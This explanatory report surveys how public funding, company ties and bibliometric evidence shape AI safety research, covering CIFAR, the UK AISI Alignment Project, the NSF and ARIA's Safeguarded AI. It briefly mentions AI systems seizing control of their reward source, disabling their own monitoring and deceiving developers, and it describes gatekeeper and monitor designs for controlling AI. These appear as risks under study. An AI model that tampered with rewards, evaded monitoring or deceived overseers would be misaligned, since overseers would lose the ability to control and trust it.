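Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is the clearest case of publicly supported research changing what companies study. In the early 2000s, neural networks were out of favour with most AI researchers. CIFAR, a charity funded by Canadian governments and private donors, started a programme to study them in 2004 under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, who later founded Mila, and Yann LeCun of New York University also took part.

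In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an image recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The three worked in a publicly funded group at a Canadian university. Google bought their small company in 2013 and hired them, and Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI lab later that year. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, where he led Superalignment and helped set the company's alignment agenda.

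Canadian funding was not enough by itself. Researchers elsewhere contributed, and the OECD's essay points out that deep learning also benefited from graphics chips designed for computer games, without which other AI techniques might have won. But CIFAR supported a small group of scientists for many years, when companies had little reason to. Officials could let them continue without having to predict that neural networks would succeed.

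A similar exchange took place in Edmonton, where Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta had helped develop reinforcement learning. DeepMind opened its first lab outside Britain there in 2017, led by Sutton and two colleagues who kept their university posts. By then the company had hired nearly a dozen of the university's graduates. It closed the lab in January 2023.

The 2023 study in *Science* showed that moving from a university to a company is now normal, but its figures don't separate people trained by public institutes from those who had other funding. Such a move is not always a loss to the institute. Canada's targets count the graduates its chairholders supervise, so an institute can meet them even if every graduate goes to work for a company.

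The UK AISI has recruited from technology companies as well as from universities and intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). One recruit, a computer scientist named Davies, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

Government testers also influence companies' work. Davies told The Star that companies try to fix the problems the institute finds and then report back. Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate incidents, including one connected with the UK AISI's cyber testing, and Lindsey gave the need for such investigations as a reason for the team's new priorities. Testing has a narrower influence than deep learning did, since it directs attention to particular faults in models that companies have already decided to build, whereas deep learning changed the whole basis of their research.

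### From companies to public institutes

Joint appointments let a researcher work for a company while keeping a university or institute post. Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor and member of Mila, led Facebook's Montreal AI lab from 2017. Hugo Larochelle, who led Google's AI research group in the city, was also a member of Mila and became its scientific director in 2025. Hinton was Vector's chief scientific adviser while working part-time for Google. Sanja Fidler, a co-founder of Vector, has led an Nvidia lab in Toronto since 2018. The leaders of DeepMind's Edmonton office belonged to Amii.

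These arrangements helped keep well-known researchers in Canada, the main purpose of the country's 2017 strategy. They also gave students contact with people who had access to large models and computing power. But a researcher with two employers may choose questions that interest both, and a student may find it harder to pursue work that could embarrass a supervisor's company.

American companies have helped fund NSF institutes. Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel contributed to the 2021 round, and Capital One and Intel to the 2025 round. Google promised $5 million for an institute on how people and AI systems interact, about a quarter of a typical $20 million award. The NSF ran the competition and chose the winners, which limited Google's control over individual projects. Google could still influence the programme by paying for a theme it found useful.

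Companies contribute to the Alignment Project, a UK AISI fund for alignment research. In February 2026 it had more than £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, as do CIFAR and several public agencies. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

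Companies have some say in the fund through its seven-member advisory board. Its members include Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Bengio and the head of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, are also members. Because several rival companies and public bodies pay into the fund, no single company can easily direct it towards its own products.

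Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend much more on two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) confirms that they have pledged up to £200 million. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million consists of model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' contribution is cash.

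Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of money, because it cannot use them to pay biologists, buy laboratory equipment or rent a rival company's model. Their value in pounds also depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic charge. The government has set the lab's initial aims, which are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The companies are therefore likely to influence the lab's methods more than its aims, since researchers with plenty of free credits have a reason to try a general-purpose language model first.

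The lab will have some alternatives. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide specialised biology models, and Google DeepMind plans research collaborations. The government also wants philanthropic funding. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but the Cabinet Office has not yet named its members.

### Do company ties bend public research?

Critics worry that these ties keep public researchers from taking up some topics. A scientist who relies on a company's data or models can most easily study questions the company is happy to support. The OECD's essay refers to evidence that public labs have skewed their priorities when they took private funding or needed companies' infrastructure. It also notes that companies may have reasons to play down the weaknesses of techniques their products depend on.

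Government may also have mixed interests. Britain signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, and ChatGPT already supports several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's set of AI assistants, according to the UK government. A ministry that uses a company's products may be less eager to fund research that makes them look unsafe, although there is no evidence of this at the UK AISI. The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

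The publication evidence is too weak to support the critics' argument. In the research described in the OECD's essay, some of the elite universities that work most with companies had similar, relatively narrow research interests, but the researchers could not tell whether the companies had caused this. Academics and companies may both have chosen deep learning because it worked well, or because good software and hardware for it were already available. Competition to publish could also push academics towards the same popular methods without any company paying them.

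Co-authorship measures contact more directly. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) used authors' affiliations to examine 20,549 papers presented at two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023, and found that 1,919 of them, about 9%, had authors from both companies and academia. The share was roughly flat until 2017, rose until about 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Judging by the first author, academics led most of the joint papers. The content of the joint papers did not differ significantly from that of the other papers.

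This is evidence against the idea that working with a company usually takes academics into unusual subjects. Companies may still have a broader influence, since joint papers would also look ordinary if the whole field had already moved towards companies' interests. First authorship is an imperfect guide to who chose the topic, because a student first author may have done the work during a company internship. The study also counted all organisations other than companies as academic, including government bodies and non-profits, so its results cannot show whether state-funded institutes behave differently from universities.

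Defenders of company ties reply that public researchers could not study current models without them. The change at Anthropic strengthens this argument, because if models do more of their reasoning internally, outsiders who see only written answers will miss more of what matters for safety. Public researchers who refused all company help would be more independent but would know less about the systems that most need independent study.

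How much independence a public institute loses by working with a company depends partly on the terms. A company that pays into a shared fund gives up most of its control over who gets the money, but one that supplies its own models keeps more, particularly if it can withdraw them and no rival offers a substitute. OpenAI has done both in Britain, and its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project gives it less leverage over public research than its £100 million in credits and access for the Biosecurity Lab.

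Britain is also trying to reduce the need for such help. UKRI is funding two university labs to look for different ways of building AI. The SOFAIR Lab at University College London will develop open-source models, partly to make Britain less dependent on a few suppliers. The BOLD Lab at Oxford will look for more efficient and open methods. Its leader, Jakob Foerster, argues that Britain cannot win by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing power.

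The two labs are part of a four-year, £1.6 billion UKRI plan, so they should have more time to pursue an unfashionable idea than a company that budgets by the quarter. Researchers studying how today's closed models fail will still need access to those models. The labs will also have to compete with companies for staff. DSIT has set aside £2 million for each lab to hire at least ten doctoral students. If the recent pattern continues, most of those students will go on to work in industry.

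## What the publication record shows about topics and safety

Public institutes and companies both publish papers, so researchers can compare their topics through bibliometric studies, which count and classify papers, authors, funders and citations. Most such studies of AI compare companies with universities. None appears to compare state-funded AI institutes as a group with companies, so universities have to stand in for the institutes.

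### How a bibliometric study works

Researchers who study the publication record first choose which papers to count, such as all papers accepted at certain conferences or all papers mentioning language models in a database. This choice can undercount company research, because companies post some of their work only on their own websites. OpenAlex, a large open index of research, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss, Moure and colleagues used it for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), so they collected the company's papers from its website.

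The researchers then assign each paper to organisations, usually by the employers its authors list. If the authors work for several organisations, the researchers can count the paper in full for each one, leave it out or divide it between them. Under the last method, called fractional counting, a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

Classifying papers by topic is harder, because a simple keyword search also catches irrelevant ones. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* that searching for "fairness" returned a paper about Wi-Fi networks. Many researchers therefore train software on examples or have a language model read each title and abstract, but both methods still require someone to decide what counts as safety.

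Finally, the researchers count papers and citations. Citations show how much other researchers use a paper, but they take years to build up. A few papers receive most of them, so a high average may come from a handful of famous papers.

### Safety topics at companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues studied 9,439 papers on generative AI, mainly models that produce text, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Under fractional counting, the companies had 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations and the universities had 3,578 papers with 78,858, or about 78 citations per corporate paper and 22 per academic paper.

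Average citations per paper varied widely among the companies. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Google DeepMind's 72, but Microsoft's averaged 32, close to the University of Washington's 30. The sample lacks OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise the average for all the companies from 78 to about 87.

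Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy. This research made up 16% of the leading AI companies' papers and 12% of the leading universities'.

In safety research, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output on both grew quickly. Most of this work concerns models before release, and only about 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt in any depth with models already in use. The companies published little on policy or on how released products affect people, and research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from the universities.

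To look more closely at deployment, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas of high risk:

| Area | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
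| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Neither side published much on these areas, which together made up 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate ones. The gap was widest in medicine and misinformation, where the universities published about six times as many papers as the companies, compared with 2.3 times as many overall. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to accuracy (1.6% against 0.8%), perhaps because customers complain about wrong answers and broken code.

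The keyword search was crude. It would count a paper on using a language model to summarise hospital records under medicine even if the paper had nothing to do with safety. The table is therefore a better guide to which uses of AI each side wrote about than to how much each side worked on the risks of those uses.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of deployment to commercial incentives and to a concern about catastrophic risks that directs attention to the model rather than the product. The argument about incentives is plausible. Companies could study deployment more easily than anyone else because they hold the records of how people use their products, but a published finding of harm could help someone who is suing them. For the same reason, though, companies may do such research and keep it private, in which case their papers would understate how much they do.

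### Why a larger study found companies doing less

Ahmed and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared 679,919 papers from 1,771 firms that held an AI patent with 5,265,419 papers from 100 leading universities, all peer-reviewed and published between 2010 and 2022. Of the 519 firms that had published AI research, only 34.5% had published anything on responsible AI. The 100 firms with the most AI papers also devoted a smaller share of their output to responsible AI than the 100 universities did. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates similar to those of elite universities.

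Companies also participated much less in responsible AI conferences than in general ones. Between 2018 and 2022, more than 250 firms presented work at each of ten leading general AI conferences, while the three main responsible AI conferences attracted 33, 28 and 6 firms. Companies contributed to 20% to 23% of the papers at the responsible AI conferences throughout this period, while their share at the general conferences rose from 29% to 37%. Still, half of the 50 most-cited papers at the responsible AI conferences had an author from a company.

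When firms did study responsible AI, they favoured technical subjects such as explaining a model's outputs. Academics wrote more about human rights, moral questions and environmental costs. Ahmed and colleagues excluded joint papers from this comparison, which left 10,408 papers by academics and only 391 by company staff.

The two studies disagree partly because they cover different firms. Five companies that build large models have more reason to study safety than the average holder of an AI patent. The definitions also differ. Ahmed and colleagues trained their software on papers from the three responsible AI conferences, so it identified work that resembled those papers. Strauss and colleagues used a definition that included alignment. They would count a paper on stopping a model from deceiving its developers as safety research, but Ahmed and colleagues' software might well have classed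 it as ordinary AI research.

Research on AI ethics and research on AI safety have little contact with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the group with little or no engagement. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they built that half of the collection partly from the work of 35 well-known labs and researchers. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the collection can't show which organisations do the most safety research, because the choice of labs would largely determine the answer.

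### How large the safety field is

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, wrote in *How we define AI safety tools* that there are no widely accepted standards for what counts as AI safety research. It adopted a very broad definition and trained software to apply it. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses this method, reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research.

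Safety makes up a smaller share of research when it is defined more narrowly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model sorted the papers, with fairness and general reliability as separate categories from AI safety, and classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. For 2019 to 2023, nearly the same years as ETO's count, safety's share was just under 1%. Strauss and colleagues found far higher shares, 12% and 16%, partly because they counted more subjects as safety and partly because they looked only at generative AI.

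In the conference data, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. Ahmed and colleagues' data end in 2022 and Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025, so both datasets predate most of this work.

### Whether companies narrow AI research

A company could also influence research by drawing the whole field towards a few methods. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in papers posted online, usually before peer review. They used software to identify topics from words that tend to appear together, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed.

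Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research grew after 2012 but levelled off from about 2017. They also drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on computer vision, language, recommendations and advertising, and less on health, ethics and law. But they also did relatively more work on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), which many later researchers count as safety work. Companies favoured technical safety problems over social ones, much as they did in the later studies.

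The evidence that companies research a narrower range of topics is weaker when organisations are compared individually. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations in 18 versions of an analysis that adjusted for how much each published. Judging by the test statistics, companies were significantly narrower, at the 5% level, in only five versions. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, although the margins of error were wide. Those four universities are among the six in Strauss and colleagues' sample, so that sample may understate how far companies differ from universities in general.

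CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, mapped a decade of papers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that the companies often focused on very different parts of AI. None appeared to prioritize interpretability or fairness. The finding on interpretability is now out of date, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams working on it. Interpretability is also the largest safety subject at the three machine learning conferences, with 657 papers.

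### Sorting papers by who paid for them

All these studies sort papers by where the authors work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorts them by funder instead, which comes closer to testing the effect of public money. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 and identifies funders from the papers' acknowledgements.

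| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Company-funded papers received about twice as many citations as those with public or non-profit funding, but the type of funder explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and incorrectly put the share of variation explained at 13.3%. That share is the square of the correlation.

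They looked at which academic fields the papers cited, but did not measure safety research. Company-funded papers made 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for papers that named no funder. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while publicly funded ones leaned more towards theory. Citations to whole fields measure topic only roughly, but they give little reason to think that public money led researchers to very different subjects.

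The groups are also imprecise. Gnewuch and Ruas combined public and non-profit funders, although the three funders that appeared most often were public: the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, the German Research Foundation and EPSRC, which pays the Alan Turing Institute's core grant. Company employees seldom list their employer as a funder, so the group with no named funder probably contains a good deal of corporate research. Many papers list both a company and a public agency, but Gnewuch and Ruas put each paper in only one group.

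### What citations measure

Citation counts may reflect access to large models as much as the quality of ideas. Only a few organisations could train the largest models, and thousands of researchers cited the papers that introduced them. Companies also release software that becomes standard, such as Meta's PyTorch, and researchers cite the accompanying paper when they use it. Neither kind of citation is evidence that companies choose better research questions.

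The timing supports this explanation. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) reports that an earlier study of 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016 found corporate and academic papers to be of similar quality, with no significant citation lead for companies. Färber and Tampakis found a clear lead in more recent data. The lead therefore seems to have emerged as computing power became more important, though the two studies used different methods.

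However, computing power doesn't depend only on whether an institution is a company or a university. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. It found 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies, an average of about eight per academic institution and nine per company. Google and Microsoft published the most, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford. A rich university may therefore have more in common with a technology company than with a small university.

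Citations are a poor measure of whether a state-funded institute has produced useful safety research. Reporting a dangerous flaw to a company may do more good than publishing a highly cited paper, yet earn no citations. Counting papers by topic avoids this problem, but the results depend heavily on how researchers count joint work.

### Who gets credit for a joint paper

An invented example shows how much the counting rule can matter. Suppose public institutes and companies publish 100 papers between them. Sixty have only public authors, and 3 of these are about safety. Twenty have only company authors, and 4 are about safety. The other 20 have authors from both, and 6 are about safety.

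| Treatment of joint papers | Public safety share | Company safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 of 60 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Give each side half | 6 of 70 (about 9%) | 7 of 30 (about 23%) |
| Count them in full for both | 9 of 80 (about 11%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The public share more than doubles even though the set of papers is the same, because safety is far more common among the joint papers (30%) than among the purely public ones (5%). The company share changes less because companies already do a lot of safety work alone.

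The counting rule affects claims about who produces the field's safety research even more. Of the 13 safety papers in the example, public institutes wrote 3 alone (23%) but took part in 9 (69%). Both figures are correct, so a minister could cite the higher one to praise the institutes and a critic could cite the lower one to call for cuts.

In conference data posted on LessWrong, the state-funded institute Mila led 46 safety papers and Google DeepMind led 42. This does not show that Mila leads more safety research than DeepMind, because the classifier applied a looser standard to organisations that aren't companies. It counted some papers as led by Mila when Mila's members had only co-written or mentored them, but did not do the same for DeepMind. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

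Other counting rules can understate the work of public institutes. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author a single employer, choosing one in their sample where possible. A researcher with posts at both Mila and Google would have counted only towards Google, because Mila was not in the sample. Such joint appointments are common in Canada, so a similar study of Canadian institutes could miss much of their work.

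Missing information about authors' employers adds to the uncertainty. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, reports that the number of academic papers grew by about 22% in 2025, company papers by 36.4% and joint papers by 16%. The total grew by 35.6%, so papers with no identifiable affiliation must have grown faster than that. Without knowing who wrote them, it is hard to be sure that companies increased their output faster than universities.

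### State-funded institutes in the data

The universities in these studies are an imperfect substitute for state-funded institutes. Four of the six in Strauss and colleagues' sample are private, and all six combine government grants with other income, such as fees and donations. Their researchers can also choose subjects that a government testing institute could not. A difference between these universities and companies might therefore come from academic freedom or the need to train students rather than from public funding.

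Researchers already have some of the data needed to study state-funded institutes directly. The register that both Klinger and colleagues and Färber and Tampakis used has separate categories for government bodies and research facilities. Färber and Tampakis included only companies and educational institutions. Klinger and colleagues found that government bodies made up a smaller share of AI research than of other research, but they grouped all non-company organisations together when comparing topics.

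A study of government AI research would have plenty of papers to examine. In Stanford University's 2021 AI Index, as quoted by Färber and Tampakis, government institutions were the second-largest source of peer-reviewed AI papers in both the European Union (17.2%) and China (15.6%), after universities. In the United States, companies came second, with 19.2%. A study confined to American organisations would therefore miss much of the world's government research. ETO did include other countries, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, was among its top ten producers of highly cited safety articles.

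A government category would still not match state-funded institutes very well, because it would leave out non-profits such as Mila. Someone would have to list the institutes by hand and check who funds each one.

Mila, the only state-funded institute with a separate figure for safety, had 46 safety papers from 23 conferences over eight years. Mila (2026) counted 82 papers with at least one affiliated author at a single conference in July 2026. Safety has therefore probably been a small part of Mila's work over the whole period, though its share may have grown recently, as it has in the rest of the field.

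Conference papers are a particularly poor guide to the work of government testing institutes. Only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers were about evaluating dangerous capabilities and only 3 were about biological risks, though both are among the main subjects of the British and American institutes. Much of this work appears in reports instead, and some may be too sensitive to publish.

Researchers also cannot infer topics from budgets. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compares grants with publications, found that government money for safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, but that funding and research rarely moved together. Interpretability attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Companies and universities can pay for research out of their general budgets, so a list of grants omits much of the money spent on a subject.

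Canada's five-year research chairs would allow a better test, because they do not prescribe a subject. A study could compare chairholders' publications before and after the award with those of similar researchers without one. If chairholders moved towards safety more than the others did, the funding would be a likely cause. If both groups moved at the same rate, the chairholders were probably following the field.

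## Safety research paid for by governments

Before 2023, most safety work at publicly funded AI institutes focused on responsible AI. Researchers studied whether a bank's model treated loan applicants fairly, whether a doctor could see why a system had recommended a treatment, and whether a model could leak personal records from its training data. The Alan Turing Institute checked models for fairness, CIFAR held events on ethics and inequality, and the NSF funded two institutes under the theme of trustworthy AI. These subjects suited public funders because hospitals, courts and welfare offices were already legally required to avoid discrimination and protect personal data.

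Companies were meanwhile building alignment teams. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements. People compared pairs of short video clips, and the system learned to produce the behaviour they preferred. Companies later used the same approach to train chatbots to follow instructions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that people struggle to specify exactly what they want, so a system may meet its stated goal in a harmful way. Even when the stated goal is right, a system may learn a different one, such as taking control of the source of its rewards.

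Dalrymple and colleagues argue that unfair decisions and catastrophic failures raise similar technical problems. A hiring model that rejects qualified women and a future AI agent that disables its own monitoring could both result from training that left out something people cared about. A funder with a limited budget still has to choose which problem to study, and until 2023 public funders mostly paid for research on harms that were already happening.

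### The turn to severe risk

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments took up the concern at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Several then began paying for research on the risks that AI might help people build weapons or might itself escape human control.

The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews existing research for governments. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and UK AISI provides the secretariat, so that institute's budget covers at least part of the cost. There is no separate figure for the cost of the whole project. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Ninety-six experts contributed to that edition,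 which came out in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026.

The 2025 edition covered biological weapons, loss of control, bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Governments had widened the meaning of safety without dropping their earlier concerns. The experts also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for strong evidence of a risk, but may impose unnecessary rules if they act early. Research grants can ease the dilemma by helping researchers produce evidence sooner.

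### The NSF's programme and its private donors

The NSF began funding AI safety research before the Bletchley summit, with money from philanthropists. In February 2023 it invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two closely linked American funders. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the programme was worth $20 million and took a year to negotiate. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers, from its grants for reducing risks from advanced AI. Private donors worried about catastrophe therefore helped bring AI safety into a public agency that had mostly funded other work.

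The NSF defined safety broadly, seeking both systems that could withstand extreme events and ways to monitor systems for unusual or unsafe behaviour. Reviewers judged proposals on the agency's usual criteria of scientific merit and wider benefits. In the first round, the NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov, or about $1 million each.

One project with funding from the partnership tests safety tools on small self-driving cars. The researchers create driving scenarios with a simulator and real model vehicles, then check whether their methods still work, according to the award text that Grant Engine reproduces. Such tests are cheap and crashes hurt nobody. They fit the NSF's definition of safety well, but they can show little about whether a large language model will deceive its users.

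The programme has since ended, at least in its original form. The NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set a second and last deadline in January 2024, and the agency has archived it. A possible successor is AI Forge, a forum for university researchers that the NSF planned with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, reported in 2026 that the two agencies expected to award about $750,000 to $3 million per project and hoped to launch AI Forge that summer.

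### ARIA's search for mathematical guarantees

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, runs the largest of these grant programmes, Safeguarded AI. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI systems to come with the kind of safety assurance that engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

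Ordinary testing cannot provide this, as Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI*, because testers try a limited number of prompts and users will try others. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers in that time. The 0.1% limit also holds only if users write the same sorts of prompts as the testers, and attackers will write different ones.

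Dalrymple wanted a limit that would hold in every plausible situation, including ones nobody had tried. If *I* is the set of all plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite, the probability of an unsafe outcome has to be at most *p* for every condition in *I*. For a system that controls an electricity grid, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, build a world model, a mathematical description of how demand, weather and power stations affect the grid. It has to include what they are unsure about.
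2. They write a safety specification, for example that the chance of a major blackout in a year must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. Developers train an AI controller to run the grid, and another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
4. A small, trusted program, the verifier, checks the proof. The AI system that found the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a faulty proof will fail the check.
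5. Operators let the controller run within the limits that the proof covers. A monitor compares the real grid with the world model, and a simpler backup controller can take over if they diverge.

Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. He hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

A proof about a complicated system is often too hard to write directly, so some of ARIA's researchers look for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but fairly easy to check. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a project on one type, the supermartingale certificate. For this type, researchers give every state of the system a danger score, which is never negative and is at least 1 in any unsafe state. They prove that, on average, the score never rises from one step to the next.

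The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore no more than the starting score. If a grid starts with a score of 0.0001, its chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000, since a higher chance would push the average score above its starting value. A neural network can search for a suitable score, and the verifier then only has to check the rules. Giacobbe's project extends the method to requirements about the order and timing of events.

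Such a proof applies to the world model, and the real grid may behave differently. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, acknowledges this limit in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writing that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against". Engineers can define a blackout precisely, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The approach is therefore much more promising for grids and software than for general-purpose assistants.

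### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA selected applicants through a separate call for each part of the programme. It funded 22 theory projects, at least seven of which had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. In April 2025 nine more teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, began work on uses in particular industries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

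ARIA had planned to give the biggest single award, £18 million, to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning behind the gatekeeper. It cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have picked none of the applicants. Companies' models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

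The £18 million went instead to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan of May 2026, Ammann also judged that countries were now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The original plan had depended on developers keeping dangerous models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that they would not. A gatekeeper around someone else's copy of a powerful model will not stop attackers who can download their own, but better-protected software might.

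ARIA therefore dropped its next round of grants for energy, medicine and other industries and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects with £22 million in funding will try to prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. DARPA's earlier HACMS programme used formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter, and the software withstood prolonged attack by expert testers. The work took a great deal of human effort, but ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of it. The cybersecurity call was still open in December 2026.

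### UK AISI's Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and later raised the total to £27 million. The fund attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Staff shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners received between £50,000 and £1 million each, and the fund could also give them computing power.

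One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a system called Scientist AI. It has two main parts, one that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, since a system without goals should be less likely to deceive. Another part of the system records where information came from and how reliable it is. Bengio is on the fund's advisory board, which is a potential conflict of interest, though the institute's account of the selection does not mention the board.

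In February 2026 the UK government promised a second funding round that summer, but it did not take place. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The 60 funded projects continue, but the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out have not been able to apply again.

The institute has also funded research on harm after deployment. When it announced its "systemic safety" grants, it said it had so far concentrated on AI models, but that the risks also depended on the systems around them. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study the use of AI in areas such as finance, health care and transport, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The grants total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's total.

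### Canada's mixture of old and new risks

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, divides its research between two bodies. The National Research Council studies the government's priorities, such as cybersecurity. CIFAR received C$27 million to run a more open programme for researchers across the country. Its directors decided to start with current and emerging risks rather than possible threats from AI to humanity's survival, as Lowey reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025).

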